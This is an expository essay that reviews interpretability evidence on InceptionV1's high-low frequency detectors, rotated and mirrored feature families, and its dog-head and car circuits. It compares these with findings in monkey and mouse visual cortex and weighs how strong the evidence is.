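Similar pictures could come from different mechanisms. In 2020, Olah and colleagues called their own evidence for universality anecdotal and asked researchers to find matching features over several layers of several networks, with the same pattern of weights between them. The team behind the later article took one step in this direction. They factored the weights feeding the detectors in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3 and found a high-frequency and a low-frequency factor in each network, again with nearly opposite maps.

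This is good evidence that different architectures arrive at the same two-part construction. But it covers only one step of the circuit, and the article doesn't trace the boundary detectors in the other networks. The team also chose the examples for their resemblance and didn't say how many networks it had searched. Most of the networks learned from the same set of photographs, which often show a sharp subject in front of a blurred background. The team expects that one could create a training set that produces no such detectors.

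Independent evidence from AlexNet appeared a few months before the Circuits thread opened. In *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity in a deep convolutional neural network*, Entezari and Bair (2019) asked what blur-preferring units respond to in natural images. They showed AlexNet 362 simple shapes at seven levels of blur. In the second layer, 28 of 256 units responded more strongly, on average, to shapes with an intermediate level of blur than to sharp or extremely blurred ones. Only seven units met a stricter criterion.

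One of the seven, unit 41, responded when the lower left of its window was blurred or blank and the upper right contained fine texture. The reverse arrangement suppressed it. Entezari and Bair called such units blur-contrast boundary units. They noted that brightness might also affect unit 41's response, because its preferred patches tended to be lighter on one side.

Uniformly blurred shapes are a poor test for units of this kind, since blurring raises the response from one half of the window and lowers it from the other. Entezari and Bair therefore inspected the preferred image patches of all 256 units. Judging by eye, they classed 36 units (14%) as primarily selective for boundaries in blur and another 16 as secondarily so. They used a different visualization method from the Clarity team and started from a different question, but described much the same feature in the same layer of the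 same network. This makes it unlikely that the Clarity team imagined the feature, but it doesn't show that the feature occurs in any other network.

### Blur in the monkey's visual cortex

Entezari and Bair took their shapes from an experiment on macaques. *Joint coding of shape and blur in area V4* (Oleskiw, Nowack and Pasupathy, 2018) reports recordings from 65 neurons in V4, an intermediate area of the visual cortex where many cells respond to the shape of an outline. As blur increased, 42 of the neurons responded less and less. Another 11, or about 17%, responded most to an intermediate amount of blur.

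Blurring a shape also makes it larger and fainter, so Oleskiw and colleagues tested separately whether size or intensity could explain the neurons' preference for blur. When they made the shapes 10% larger or smaller for 26 neurons, the preference changed little. They also compared responses to blurred shapes and sharp ones of equal average intensity. The responses differed significantly in 31 of 34 neurons, so a preference for faint shapes couldn't account for the effect of blur. In a third analysis, changes in the curvature of the outline didn't explain it either.

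This is solid evidence that some neurons in the primate brain respond to blur, but not that any of them are high-low frequency detectors, because each shape was blurred equally all the way round and the background was plain. A neuron that compares sharp texture on one side with smooth texture on the other might have gone unnoticed in this experiment, as such units did in AlexNet. Entezari and Bair predicted that neurons of this kind could exist in the cortex and suggested looking for them in V4.

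More recent work on V4 supports a looser similarity. In a 2026 paper, whose abstract is reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain*, Benjamin Cowley and colleagues trained a network of 60 million parameters to predict the responses of V4 neurons, then compressed it into models with 5,000 times fewer parameters. The compact models share similar filters in their early stages and combine them differently later on. The fifteen high-low frequency detectors likewise share two factors but arrange them differently. But reusing early filters is an efficient design for almost any set of detectors, and the neuron model that Cowley's team examined in detail responds to dots, so it provides no evidence about boundaries between textures.

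### Two-part receptive fields in the mouse

The closest biological match so far comes from mice. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), Ding, Tran and colleagues recorded thousands of neurons in V1, the first cortical area for vision, while awake mice looked at 5,100 ImageNet photographs. They trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image, then experimented on the networks instead of the mice.

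For each neuron, they optimized one image to excite it as much as possible. They also made 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping the predicted response at 85% of the maximum or higher. This method extends Cadena's work on varied feature visualizations of networks. When they showed the images to the same mice, the varied images excited the real neurons on average about 75% as strongly as the single best image did, fairly close to the prediction.

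For many neurons, one part of the receptive field contained different crops of a single texture across the varied images, while the other part contained nearly the same pattern each time. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance, because the neuron tolerates shifts of the pattern in only one of the two parts. They tested the idea by combining a fixed pattern with random crops of an optimized texture. These images excited the real neurons 86% as strongly as the original varied images did, compared with 31% for images made only of texture crops.

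The textured part had the higher frequency for about 77% of 1,200 randomly selected neurons. To test whether such neurons respond to boundaries, Ding and colleagues took the outlines of birds from photographs and filled the bird and its background with stripes. According to the models, 99.1% of the neurons responded best to an image that contained a boundary. In that image, the stripes on the two sides of the boundary differed only in frequency for 39.2% of the neurons, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. Most simulated classical cells responded best to an image with one set of stripes throughout.

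The stripe experiment ran only in the models. A model trained on photographs may predict responses to artificial patterns less accurately, and a convolutional network might itself favour texture boundaries. Because of the measurements in living mice, this objection weakens the evidence for the two-part structure much less than the evidence for the preference for frequency boundaries. Ding and colleagues also found similar two-part structure in electrode recordings and ruled out eye movements as its cause.

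The mouse neurons only partly match InceptionV1's detectors. The HF-factor responds to fine texture in general, but the mouse neurons were more selective. Their responses fell to 74% when Ding and colleagues replaced a neuron's texture with another neuron's, and to 55% when they replaced the fixed pattern with random pieces of photographs. The LF-factor responds to low frequencies at any angle, whereas the smoother part of a mouse neuron's field requires a specific pattern in a specific place.

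Ding and colleagues became more cautious about this comparison. The abstract of the preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), suggested that "universal visual representations" govern biological and artificial vision. The published abstract omits this sentence. The discussion says only that two-part fields with a frequency bias may be a common feature of both, and it cites earlier work on networks for the parallel with high-low frequency detectors.

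In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that it would be extremely strong evidence for universality if artificial networks predicted a feature that biologists then discovered. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors were a candidate for such a feature. The mouse result comes close, but it wasn't a test of the prediction, since Ding and colleagues searched broadly and noted the resemblance in what they found. The general idea wasn't new to biology either. Entezari and Bair cite work from 1998 on cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to boundaries between textures. They also cite a macaque study of V2, the area after V1, which concluded that V2 is probably not directly involved in representing shapes defined by texture.

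The biological evidence for the circuit is even weaker than the evidence for the feature. Ding and colleagues used MICrONS, a data set that combines the responses of mouse neurons with a map of their connections. They examined 706 connected pairs, with only 19 sending neurons among them. The receiving neuron tended to tolerate more variation in its input than the sending one, and this increase was slightly larger than in nearby unconnected pairs. This fits the general idea that tolerant detectors are built from simpler ones, but it doesn't show whether a neuron with a two-part field receives excitation from high-frequency cells on one side and low-frequency cells on the other, as the detectors in mixed3a do. Ding and colleagues expect finer tests of how several inputs together shape a two-part field once researchers have proofread more of the wiring map.

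## Families of rotated and mirrored features

InceptionV1 detects features as different as curves and changes of texture in much the same way. In each case, one layer contains many near-copies of a single detector at different angles, and the weights leading into them are rotated by the same angles. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) collected further families of this kind from across the network, including mirrored, rescaled and recoloured copies. They regard the symmetry as a circuit motif, a pattern that recurs in otherwise unrelated circuits. They compare it to a program in which the same function appears many times, so a reader has to work it out only once.

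### Equivariance and invariance

Let x be an image, g a transformation such as a rotation, and f(x) the list of activations of a group of units. The group is equivariant if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

On the left, g transforms the image. On the right, it rearranges the activations, so transforming the image has the same effect as passing each unit's activation to another unit in a fixed order. A unit or group of units is invariant if the transformation makes no difference at all:

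f(g·x) = f(x)

Suppose a family has eight curve units with preferred orientations 45 degrees apart. Each unit outputs 1 for a curve at its preferred orientation, 0.4 for a curve 45 degrees away, and 0 for curves further away.

| Preferred orientation of the unit | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | 225° | 270° | 315° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve at 90° | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
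| The same curve, rotated by 45° | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rotating the curve moves every activation one place to the right, and an activation in the last place would move to the first. The eight units are therefore equivariant to rotations of 45 degrees. A ninth unit that sums all eight outputs gives 1.8 before and after the rotation. It is invariant, so it can detect a curve but not which way the curve faces.

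Every convolutional network has one equivariance by design, which is that shifting the image shifts the activations, apart from the effects of pooling and skipped positions. A network in which each unit has its own weight for every pixel learns the same Gabor filters repeatedly at different positions. Convolution makes those copies unnecessary, but it doesn't provide rotated or recoloured ones, so InceptionV1 had to learn these from its training photographs.

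### The transformations in InceptionV1

Olah and colleagues give examples of several kinds of family:

| Transformation | Units | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, repeating after 360° | Curve detectors, high-low frequency detectors | Early vision |
| Rotation, repeating after 180° | Edge and line detectors | Early vision |
| Rotation, repeating after 90° | Hatch texture detectors | Early vision |
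| Scale | Circle detectors | Small circles in early layers, large ones in later layers |
| Hue | Colour centre-surround units | Up to the seventh or eighth layer |
| Hue and rotation together | Colour contrast units | Early vision |
| Horizontal reflection | Detectors for dog snouts, S-curves, a person beside an animal | Mostly middle layers |

Colour contrast units vary in hue and orientation, and different combinations of the two can describe the same detector. If a unit prefers green on the left and purple on the right, rotating it by half a turn swaps the two colours. Moving both hues halfway round the colour wheel also swaps them. A family with six hues and eight orientations would therefore contain 24 different detectors instead of 48.

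In the middle layers, rotated copies of features become less common and mirrored pairs become more common. This is probably because short edges appear at any orientation in the training photographs, but dogs seldom appear upside down.

Olah and colleagues also include looser cases, such as short-snouted and long-snouted versions of a dog head, or human and dog versions of the same feature. No simple operation on an image turns a dog into a person, so the formula doesn't apply to these pairs. They concede that the pairs fall outside the classical meaning of equivariance but consider them essentially the same phenomenon. Including them makes the idea harder to test, because almost any two similar detectors could then count as transformed copies.

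### How the weights repeat

If units in two successive layers form families under the same transformation T, the weights between them should satisfy

W(a→b) = W(T(a)→T(b))

Here a is a unit in the earlier layer, b is one in the later layer, and T(a) and T(b) are their transformed copies. For a rotation, the kernel must also rotate on its grid. Convolution imposes the same rule for shifts, because the weight between two units depends only on their relative position. Researchers have also designed networks that impose the rule for rotations and other transformations. InceptionV1 approximately follows it for rotation without any such constraint.

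A short calculation shows how this rule carries a symmetry from one layer to the next. Take two families of eight units, numbered 0 to 7 in a circle, so that unit 0 follows unit 7. Leave out the positions in the kernel, and let the weight from unit k to unit m depend only on the difference between their numbers:

z_m = b + Σ_k w(m−k) · a_k

Rotating the stimulus by 45 degrees replaces each a_k by a_(k−1). The new pre-activation of unit m is then

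b + Σ_k w(m−k) · a_(k−1) = b + Σ_j w(m−1−j) · a_j = z_(m−1)

which is the value that the previous unit had before the rotation. The second family's activations move one place, just as the first family's did. The ReLU doesn't disturb this because it treats all units alike, but the eight units do need the same bias.

### Three ways to connect families

A family of rotated or mirrored features can be built from inputs that don't change under rotation or reflection. This is called an invariant-to-equivariant circuit. The high-low frequency detectors are one example, since they arrange the same two factors at different angles. Another is a mirrored pair of units that detect a person beside an animal. Human detectors excite each unit on the side where the person should appear and inhibit it on the other side, while other inputs, mainly dog detectors, do the reverse. Both units use the same inputs,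 with mirrored kernels.

An equivariant-to-invariant circuit combines differently oriented versions of a feature into a unit that responds regardless of orientation. For example, several green-purple contrast units feed a unit that responds to green surrounded by purple. From left to right, the colour changes from purple to green at the left edge of the centre and back to purple at the right edge. The centre-surround unit therefore takes positive input from each contrast unit on the side where its colour change matches this pattern, and negative input on the opposite side. The kernel rotates with the contrast unit. Olah and colleagues point out that this is the weight pattern of the high-low frequency detectors with inputs and outputs exchanged. The dog-head circuit in the middle layers likewise combines left-facing and right-facing heads in one detector.

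Sometimes one of these circuits directly follows the other. A mixture of colour units and a mixture of black-and-white units form detectors for colour on one side and black and white on the other, at many angles. The next layer combines these into units for black and white surrounded by colour, or the reverse.

In an equivariant-to-equivariant circuit, the units in both layers vary in a property such as hue or orientation, so the weights depend on the relation between the two units. The simplest example links two layers of colour centre-surround units. Each unit receives excitation from the earlier unit with the same hue (w(0) is positive) and inhibition from units with slightly different hues (w(1) and w(−1) are negative), while the weights from units with very different hues are close to zero. Earlier in the network, units with very different hues inhibit too. Olah and colleagues explain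 that later layers receive inputs that already separate such hues, so only the similar ones still need separating. The links from early to late curve detectors follow the same rule, with orientation in place of hue.

A circuit can be equivariant to one transformation and invariant to another. Line detectors take positive input from units that detect a change of colour across the line, and negative input from units that detect a change along it. These weights rotate with the line but hardly depend on the colours involved.

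The rule also applies to scale, with the copies in different layers. In mixed3a, small curves combine to form a small circle, and in mixed4a, larger curves combine in the same arrangement to form a larger one.

### What the symmetry saves and where it fails

Two families of eight units are connected by 64 kernels, or 1,600 weights if each kernel is 5×5. If the kernels depend only on relative orientation, eight of them determine the rest, and only 200 weights need explaining. For curves, mirror symmetry should reduce this further, since the kernel for a difference of 45 degrees clockwise is the mirror image of the one for 45 degrees counterclockwise. That leaves five kernels, for differences of 0, 45, 90, 135 and 180 degrees. Reductions like this made it practical to write the curve circuit by hand.

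Some families lack certain rotated copies. The ten units in mixed3b that detect single curves leave two large gaps in the range of orientations and some smaller ones. According to *Curve Detectors*, units that respond to curves in two different orientations help fill these gaps. Gorton later used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a larger set, and found more curve features at missing orientations.

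The copies are also inexact. One unit's connections may differ slightly from the others', and a researcher who studied only the other units would miss the difference. Some inexactness is unavoidable because a square kernel lines up with its own grid only when rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees, so a 45-degree copy is an approximation.

Olah and colleagues chose the hue units in their diagram because those units have a simple circuit, and the four curve detectors because they have clean weights and are evenly spaced. Other colour units respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have more complicated weights. The diagrams therefore show the clearest cases of the symmetry, and the article does not quantify how closely the weights of typical pairs match.

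### A network with the symmetry built in

Olah and colleagues also tested whether their families would reappear in a network with rotation built into its structure. They trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1 on ImageNet, forcing half of its units to have 16 rotated copies each and the other half to be invariant to rotation. Its accuracy was "abysmal", which they attribute to a lack of tuning, but they still found counterparts of the curve, boundary, divot and oriented fur detectors in its version of mixed3b.

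The researchers count this as a successful prediction. The design guaranteed rotated copies, so the evidence lies in which features the network learned to copy. These resembled large families the researchers had already identified in InceptionV1. But they judged the resemblance themselves, by eye, and they don't say how many of their families had no counterpart.

### Measurements that don't start from the families

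Researchers can also look for symmetry across a whole layer or network, without identifying which units belong together. *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (2025) averages the kernels in each layer. Across a variety of convolutional networks and datasets, this mean kernel tends to be symmetric about its centre, and the symmetry correlates with how consistent a network is when images shift or flip. Complete families would produce such an average, since every kernel that favours the left would have a partner that favours the right. However, kernels that are each symmetric could produce the same average, so it is only weak evidence for families. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* measures the behaviour of networks instead of their weights, and finds evidence that networks with more learned translation equivariance classify ImageNet more accurately.

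*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) addresses that question directly in mixed3b. It extends the crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on language models, introduced crosscoders to find the same feature in several layers. Gorton used the method to find the same feature in 32 versions of an image, consisting of 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees and the mirror image of each.

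The crosscoder receives the activations a(I) at one point of the original image I and has to predict the activations at the corresponding point in all 32 versions:

f = ReLU(W_e · a(I) + b_e)

[a(g₁I), …, a(g₃₂I)] ≈ W_d · f + b_d

W_e and W_d are learned weights, b_e and b_d are biases, and f lists the feature strengths. Training minimizes the squared error of the prediction plus a penalty on active features, so that only a few are active at once. Gorton sampled ten points per image, favouring strong activations, and kept the points inside a circle to avoid effects from the edges of the rotated images.

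Each feature ends up with a vector made of 32 blocks. Every block describes the pattern of activity in mixed3b when the image has undergone one of the transformations. Rotating a feature therefore only requires moving its blocks round in a circle, without running the network again. To compare two features i and j with vectors d_i and d_j, Gorton took the best match over all transformations:

S(i,j) = max_g cos(d_i, g·d_j)

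The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so rotated or mirrored copies of one feature score close to 1.

Gorton then used UMAP, a method that flattens many-dimensional data into a map, to display these similarities. The features formed clusters that largely matched the hand-made families for this layer. The cluster of divots and corners spread from angular to curved shapes. An ordinary sparse autoencoder gave a map with some structure within families but less distinct boundaries between them.

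This supports the hand-made families, but only qualitatively. The similarity measure ignores orientation, so it necessarily groups rotated copies of a curve, whereas the map for the ordinary autoencoder used a measure that takes orientation into account. The separation between different kinds of feature is more informative, although UMAP can exaggerate such gaps. Gorton reports no score for how well her clusters agree with the earlier labels, so it is unclear how many units the team may have sorted wrongly.

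Comparing the blocks within a single feature gives evidence that depends less on the map. If a feature looks the same after a 180-degree turn, its blocks should repeat after 180 degrees. Gorton shows this comparison for three features of decreasing curvature. The curve feature's blocks matched again only after a full turn, whereas those of a line feature also matched after 180 degrees. Olah and colleagues had assigned these same periods to curves and lines. The training did not specify the periods, but three features are a small sample.

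### Families without separate members

A curve can also rotate by 20 degrees, and no reordering of eight units at 45-degree steps reproduces that exactly. The continuous curve manifold that Fel and colleagues found includes every angle, and a single block of directions captures all of it. They allowed this block 16 dimensions, then presented drawn curves and split its response into waves:

(cos ωθ, sin ωθ), for ω = 1, 2, 3, …

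θ is the orientation of the curve, and ω is the number of times the point goes round a circle while the curve turns once. The first three waves accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. If the curve turns by an angle α, the point for wave ω moves round its circle by ωα. This is still equivariance, but g now rotates a plane instead of reordering units, so the formula holds for any angle.

The result supports treating the curve detectors as a family rather than as separate features, since one block covers the whole range. Fel and colleagues regard the curve features from Gorton's sparse autoencoder as also being fragments of the same manifold. They examined curves because the answer was already known, so the finding may not hold for other families, such as boundaries or fur.

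Fel and colleagues' explanation of the 180-degree families is less convincing. They conclude that curve units with this period read from the second wave, but Olah and colleagues' examples of this period are edge and line detectors, not curve detectors. The second wave better fits the echoes of the early curve units in conv2d2 and mixed3a.

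## Dog heads and cars in the middle layers

Mirrored pairs of units become more common in the middle layers, where InceptionV1 starts to detect parts of animals and objects. In the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, the images become much more complex at mixed4a, the first layer after a pooling step. The labelled examples there include dog eyes, birds, bookshelves, and text or rivets. The kernel sizes imply that units in this layer have a receptive field of up to 171 pixels, compared with 91 in mixed3b. A 171-pixel field is large enough to cover most of a dog's head in an ordinary photograph.

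Olah and colleagues follow two circuits through this part of the network. One detects dog heads and runs from mixed3b to mixed4c. The other detects cars in mixed4c and continues into mixed4d. They describe each in a few paragraphs and diagrams, so these two circuits have much less published evidence than the curve detectors, which have two whole articles.

### Two pathways for dog heads

About a hundred ImageNet categories are dog breeds, and the network has many units for dogs and their heads. A dog photographed from the side may face left or right, but its breed is the same, so the network has to recognize the head in both cases.

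A single unit could detect a dog head facing either way if it had positive weights from detectors for eyes, fur and snouts across its whole kernel. But it would also respond to those features in any other arrangement.

Over three layers, InceptionV1 has one pathway of units for left-facing heads and a mirrored pathway for right-facing heads, and the two inhibit each other at each step. Later units respond to heads facing either direction. Olah and colleagues write that they were somewhat surprised that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, could learn this.

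Their diagram of the circuit contains fourteen units:

| Layer | Units in the diagram |
|---|---|
| mixed3b | 303, 404 |
| mixed4a | 222, 234, 308, 325 |
| mixed4b | 384, 409, 418, 429, 431, 443 |
| mixed4c | 254, 407 |

One of them is the dog-head detector mixed4b:409.

All six mixed4b units are in that layer's 5×5 branch. InceptionV1's units are numbered branch by branch, and the branch sizes that Szegedy and colleagues give place this one at units 384 to 447, or 64 of the layer's 512. Six units chosen at random would all be in that branch about once in 320,000 tries. The researchers chose these six because they were related, so they are not a random sample, but the result fits the earlier finding that related features gather in one branch.

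It also agrees with newer work. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) looked for features in mixed4a to mixed4e that individual units might not show, and concluded that the 5×5 branch of mixed4b specializes in animals with particular orientations or positions, such as those facing left or standing on the left side of the picture.

### How the pathways sharpen the difference

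Left-facing and right-facing heads have most of their parts in common, so a head facing one way will partly activate detectors for the other. Mutual inhibition reduces this confusion. In an invented example, a left-facing head gives the left pathway an activation of 1 and the right pathway 0.6. Each unit in the next layer has a weight of +1 from its own pathway and −0.5 from the other:

left: 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7

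right: 0.6 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.1

A second layer with the same weights gives 0.65 for the left pathway and −0.25 for the right, and the ReLU sets the negative value to zero. After two steps, the left pathway still has about two-thirds of its activity, while the right has none. The curve detectors in mixed3b lose their response to opposite curves in much the same way.

The kernels add information about position. Some units in mixed4b detect a head together with a neck, using input from head detectors in mixed4a. A dog facing left has its head to the left of its neck, so a unit that detects this pose should have positive weights from left-facing heads in the left part of its kernel. Its mirror image should have positive weights from right-facing heads in the right part. Olah and colleagues show the kernels for two such units, mixed4b:429 and mixed4b:443, and report that each detects the head only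 on the correct side.

These kernels are some of the best evidence against the idea that units merely count parts, because a unit that did so would not respond more strongly to a head on one side of its window.

### Union over cases

The two pathways end in units that respond to a head facing either way. These units are another union over cases, like the complex Gabors that respond to an edge whichever side is dark.

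On its own, a union behaves like a logical OR, which is true if at least one of its conditions holds. Mutual inhibition makes the circuit behave more like an exclusive or (XOR), which is true if exactly one condition holds. A simplified calculation shows why. Let l be the evidence for a left-facing head, r the evidence for a right-facing head, and k the strength of the inhibition:

y = ReLU(l − k·r) + ReLU(r − k·l)

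| l | r | y without inhibition (k = 0) | y with k = 0.5 | y with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Only the last row depends on k. Without inhibition, evidence for both directions produces twice the response that evidence for one direction does. With k = 0.5 the two responses are equal, and with k = 1 the response to both directions disappears, which gives an exact XOR. Olah and colleagues claim only that the circuit has "some XOR like properties", so the trained weights presumably don't produce an exact XOR.

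Suppressing the last case makes sense because one head cannot face both ways. Strong evidence for both directions at the same place probably comes from something else, such as a patch of fur with several dark spots. Two dogs facing each other need not be a problem, since convolution applies the calculation at each position separately. A 5×5 kernel in these layers reaches only two grid cells, or 32 pixels, in each direction, so heads further apart than that hardly affect each other in a single step.

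A dog looking straight at the camera is a harder case because its head could provide moderate evidence for both directions, which a strict XOR would reject. But the network has other ways to detect it. Olah and colleagues say in a note that parts of heads also influence the later head detectors through more direct pathways that bypass the left and right units. They don't say how strong these pathways are or which heads depend on them. The two mirrored pathways therefore explain only part of why the later units fire, and possibly a small part.

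When k = 1, the formula matches the one for a boundary unit that adds two opposite texture detectors, and the expanded weights cancel in the same way. Multiplying the weights from l to y gives 1 − k, which approaches zero as the inhibition approaches full strength.

The kernels that feed a union unit also differ by direction. Their areas of positive weight extend from the centre in different directions for left-facing and right-facing heads, so that the snouts meet at the same point. For example, suppose a dog's snout lies one grid cell in front of the head's centre. To put the snout in the middle of the window, the head's centre must be one cell to the right for a left-facing dog and one cell to the left for a right-facing dog. The unit therefore responds to a snout at one place with a matching head behind it on either side.

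In the diagram of this step, the unit that combines the two directions appears to be mixed4b:418, which takes its input from mixed4a. If so, some units in mixed4b already combine the two directions, while others keep them separate.

### The follow-up that did not appear

Olah and colleagues planned a later article to analyse the dog-head circuit in depth and test their account by editing the weights, but none of the nine articles in the thread does this. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, which extends the work to language models, the original thread ended in April 2021 and Distill has gone on hiatus.

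The proposed test would have checked specific predictions of the account. Setting the inhibitory weights between the pathways to zero should make the units for right-facing heads respond more to left-facing ones. Mirroring the kernel of a head-with-neck unit should make it respond to heads on the wrong side of the neck. Removing both pathways would show how much of the later units' activity comes through the more direct connections. The diagrams alone don't show whether the circuit carries most of the information about dog heads or only a little.

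Simpler tests are also missing. Olah and colleagues present one unit as a detector for dog heads in any pose. Its feature visualization has an impossible geometry but shows which parts excite the unit, and the photographs that activate the unit support the same label. They suggest rendering dog heads from many angles with a 3D model, much as they used drawn curves to test the curve detectors, but give no results. They note that such experiments take a lot of effort for abstract features, and argue that inspecting the weights remains easy. Flipping photographs from left to right would be easier still. If the two pathways mirror each other, each flip should move the activity from one pathway to the other.

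Bozoukov's work is partly similar. He used sparse autoencoders to find features in each layer, then linked them by intervening on activations instead of reading the weights. He removed the activation that best matched a feature, found the activation in the next layer that changed most, and identified the feature closest to it.

In his example, features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b both lead to a single feature in mixed4c, which resembles a union over left and right. That feature leads to three more specific ones in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dog legs. But the mixed4b features respond to animals in general, and the example gives no evidence about whether the two directions inhibit each other.

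The label of the middle feature is also uncertain. Bozoukov calls it a detector for animal faces in one place and a detector for animals near the bottom of the image in another. He followed only the largest change at each step, so the example doesn't show how much the two directions contribute to the mixed4c feature compared with its other inputs.

### Windows above wheels

The car circuit is smaller, with one main unit, mixed4c:447, and three of its inputs from mixed4b. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reports that these three have the largest weights to the car detector of any units in mixed4b, and that they represent wheels, windows and car bodies. It doesn't specify which unit represents which feature, but the order in Olah and colleagues' diagram suggests that mixed4b:237 detects windows, mixed4b:491 car bodies and mixed4b:373 wheels.

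The kernels can help check this pairing, since the window detector should have its positive weights in the upper part of the kernel and the wheel detector in the lower part. The position-by-position images in *Visualizing Weights* show windows above wheels, but this kind of display hides inhibition. In the kernels themselves, windows in the lower part and wheels in the upper part inhibit the unit. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), drawing on Olah and colleagues, uses the circuit as an example of essential inhibition and attributes the unit's selectivity to this inhibition rather than to excitation alone.

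An invented example shows how inhibition changes a unit's output. Windows contribute +1 in the upper half of the kernel and −1 in the lower half, and wheels do the reverse. A car body contributes 0.5 wherever it appears, and the bias is −1. The last column of the table gives the output with the negative weights set to zero.

| Parts in the window | With inhibition | Without inhibition |
|---|---|---|
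| Car body, windows above, wheels below | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Car body, wheels above, windows below | 0 | 0 |
| Car body, windows and wheels in both halves | 0 | 1.5 |
| Windows above, nothing else | 0 | 0 |

Without inhibition, the unit does not respond to an upside-down car, but it responds to a jumble of windows and wheels as strongly as to a real car. Inhibition stops the jumble from activating the unit because windows and wheels in the wrong places cancel the excitation from those in the right places.

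So mixed4c:447 appears to detect an arrangement of parts rather than a texture associated with cars. The arrangement is local, however. The unit belongs to the 5×5 branch of mixed4c, and the top and bottom rows of its kernel are 64 pixels apart.

That distance could help explain why ResNet-50 lost much less accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled a 3×3 grid of image pieces than when they shuffled a 6×6 grid. In an image 224 pixels wide, the pieces are about 75 and 37 pixels across, respectively. A small car could fit in one of the larger pieces, with its windows still above its wheels, but would seldom fit in one of the smaller ones. This is only a suggestion, because ResNet-50 is a different network and nobody has reported the same experiment on mixed4c:447.

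### Cars among the dog detectors

Olah and colleagues found that the car unit feeds several units in the next layer, mixed4d, that seem mainly to detect something else, particularly dogs. The layer could instead have used the car unit to build a better car detector. Their diagram shows three of the units it feeds, mixed4d:241, mixed4d:277 and mixed4d:417.

A unit that responds to several unrelated things, such as dogs and cars, is called polysemantic. In the car circuit, mixed4c has a unit that seems to detect only cars, and the mixing happens afterwards. This counts against the explanation that polysemantic units arise because the network never managed to separate the two things. Olah and colleagues conclude that such units are "in some sense, deliberate". Training has no intentions, so their claim is that spreading the car feature over other units helped the network classify images, or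 at least did little harm.

They call the arrangement superposition and suggest that it saves units for more important tasks. It works as long as dogs and cars seldom appear together. If a photograph contains only one of them, a later layer can distinguish the two from the combination of active units. A photograph of a dog in a car could cause a mistake, but such photographs are presumably rare enough for the saving to be worthwhile.

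The weights show that the car unit excites units that appear to have a different function, but not why training produced these connections. A positive weight also doesn't guarantee that a car will activate a dog unit, since other inputs may inhibit that unit at the same time. Measuring the three units' responses to photographs of cars and of dogs would settle this point, but the essay doesn't report these measurements.

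There is also some evidence that the car feature doesn't end up only in dog detectors. Rajaram and colleagues, whose automated method recovered all four units of the original car circuit, found more car-detecting units in mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d. They illustrate each unit with the photographs that activate it most, so some of these units could also respond more weakly to dogs. But if at least one unit in mixed4d detects mainly cars, the network keeps a fairly clean version of the feature alongside the mixed ones, which weakens the case for superposition as a way to save units.

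### Measured weights and inferred algorithms

The strongest evidence for both circuits is the sign and position of the weights. Anyone can check in the published network that the window detector excites mixed4c:447 from above. Weights expanded through a bottleneck are approximate, but these are so strong and orderly that the approximation is unlikely to reverse the overall pattern.

The labels "wheel", "window" and "left-facing head" are less certain because they are interpretations of feature visualizations and photographs. Interpretation matters more here than in the early layers, because a researcher can't easily draw dog heads that differ only in direction. If mixed4b:373 responded to any dark disc near the ground, its weight to the car unit would be the same, but "windows above wheels" would be a less accurate description.

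The verbal algorithm also assumes that the named inputs account for most of the unit's behaviour. If we expand the weights through the bottleneck, mixed4c:447 has 25 weights from each of the 512 units in mixed4b, or 12,800 in total. The three named inputs supply 75 of them. These weights are large and may well account for most of the activity on photographs of cars, but Olah and colleagues don't report their share. Attribution on such photographs could measure it.

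Olah and colleagues have seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors but at most four for dog heads and cars: feature visualizations, photographs, readable weights from earlier units, and some information about how later units use the result. For dog heads and cars, they don't report responses to artificial images, how activity shifts when an image is rotated or flipped, or a hand-built version of either circuit.

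The way later units use the car unit is also weaker evidence for its label than the way they use curve detectors. Spirals contain curves, so a spiral detector's connection to a curve detector supports the curve detector's label. Detecting dogs doesn't obviously require detecting cars, so a dog detector's connection to the car unit, mixed4c:447, makes sense only if one already accepts superposition or if the unit responds to something besides cars.

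The accounts also make claims about purpose, such as that inhibition sharpens the contrast between left and right and that superposition saves units. The first follows almost directly from arithmetic, since subtracting one pathway from the other must increase their relative difference whenever both remain active, but how much this helps the network is a separate question. The second depends on what would have happened if the network had kept separate units for cars. Comparing trained networks would test this more directly than reading the weights of one.

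### How far the path from mixed3b has been traced

The published circuits cover only some steps of the path often used to summarize the Circuits thread, which goes from edges to curves, from curves to circles and from parts to a whole car. Some of the steps they cover don't connect to each other. The table lists what researchers have described for individual units or features from mixed3b onwards, excluding the results of automated searches.

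| Step | Dog heads | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| mixed3b to mixed4a | Selected units in two mirrored pathways | No worked circuit |
| mixed4a to mixed4b | Selected units, with kernels for heads and necks | No worked circuit |
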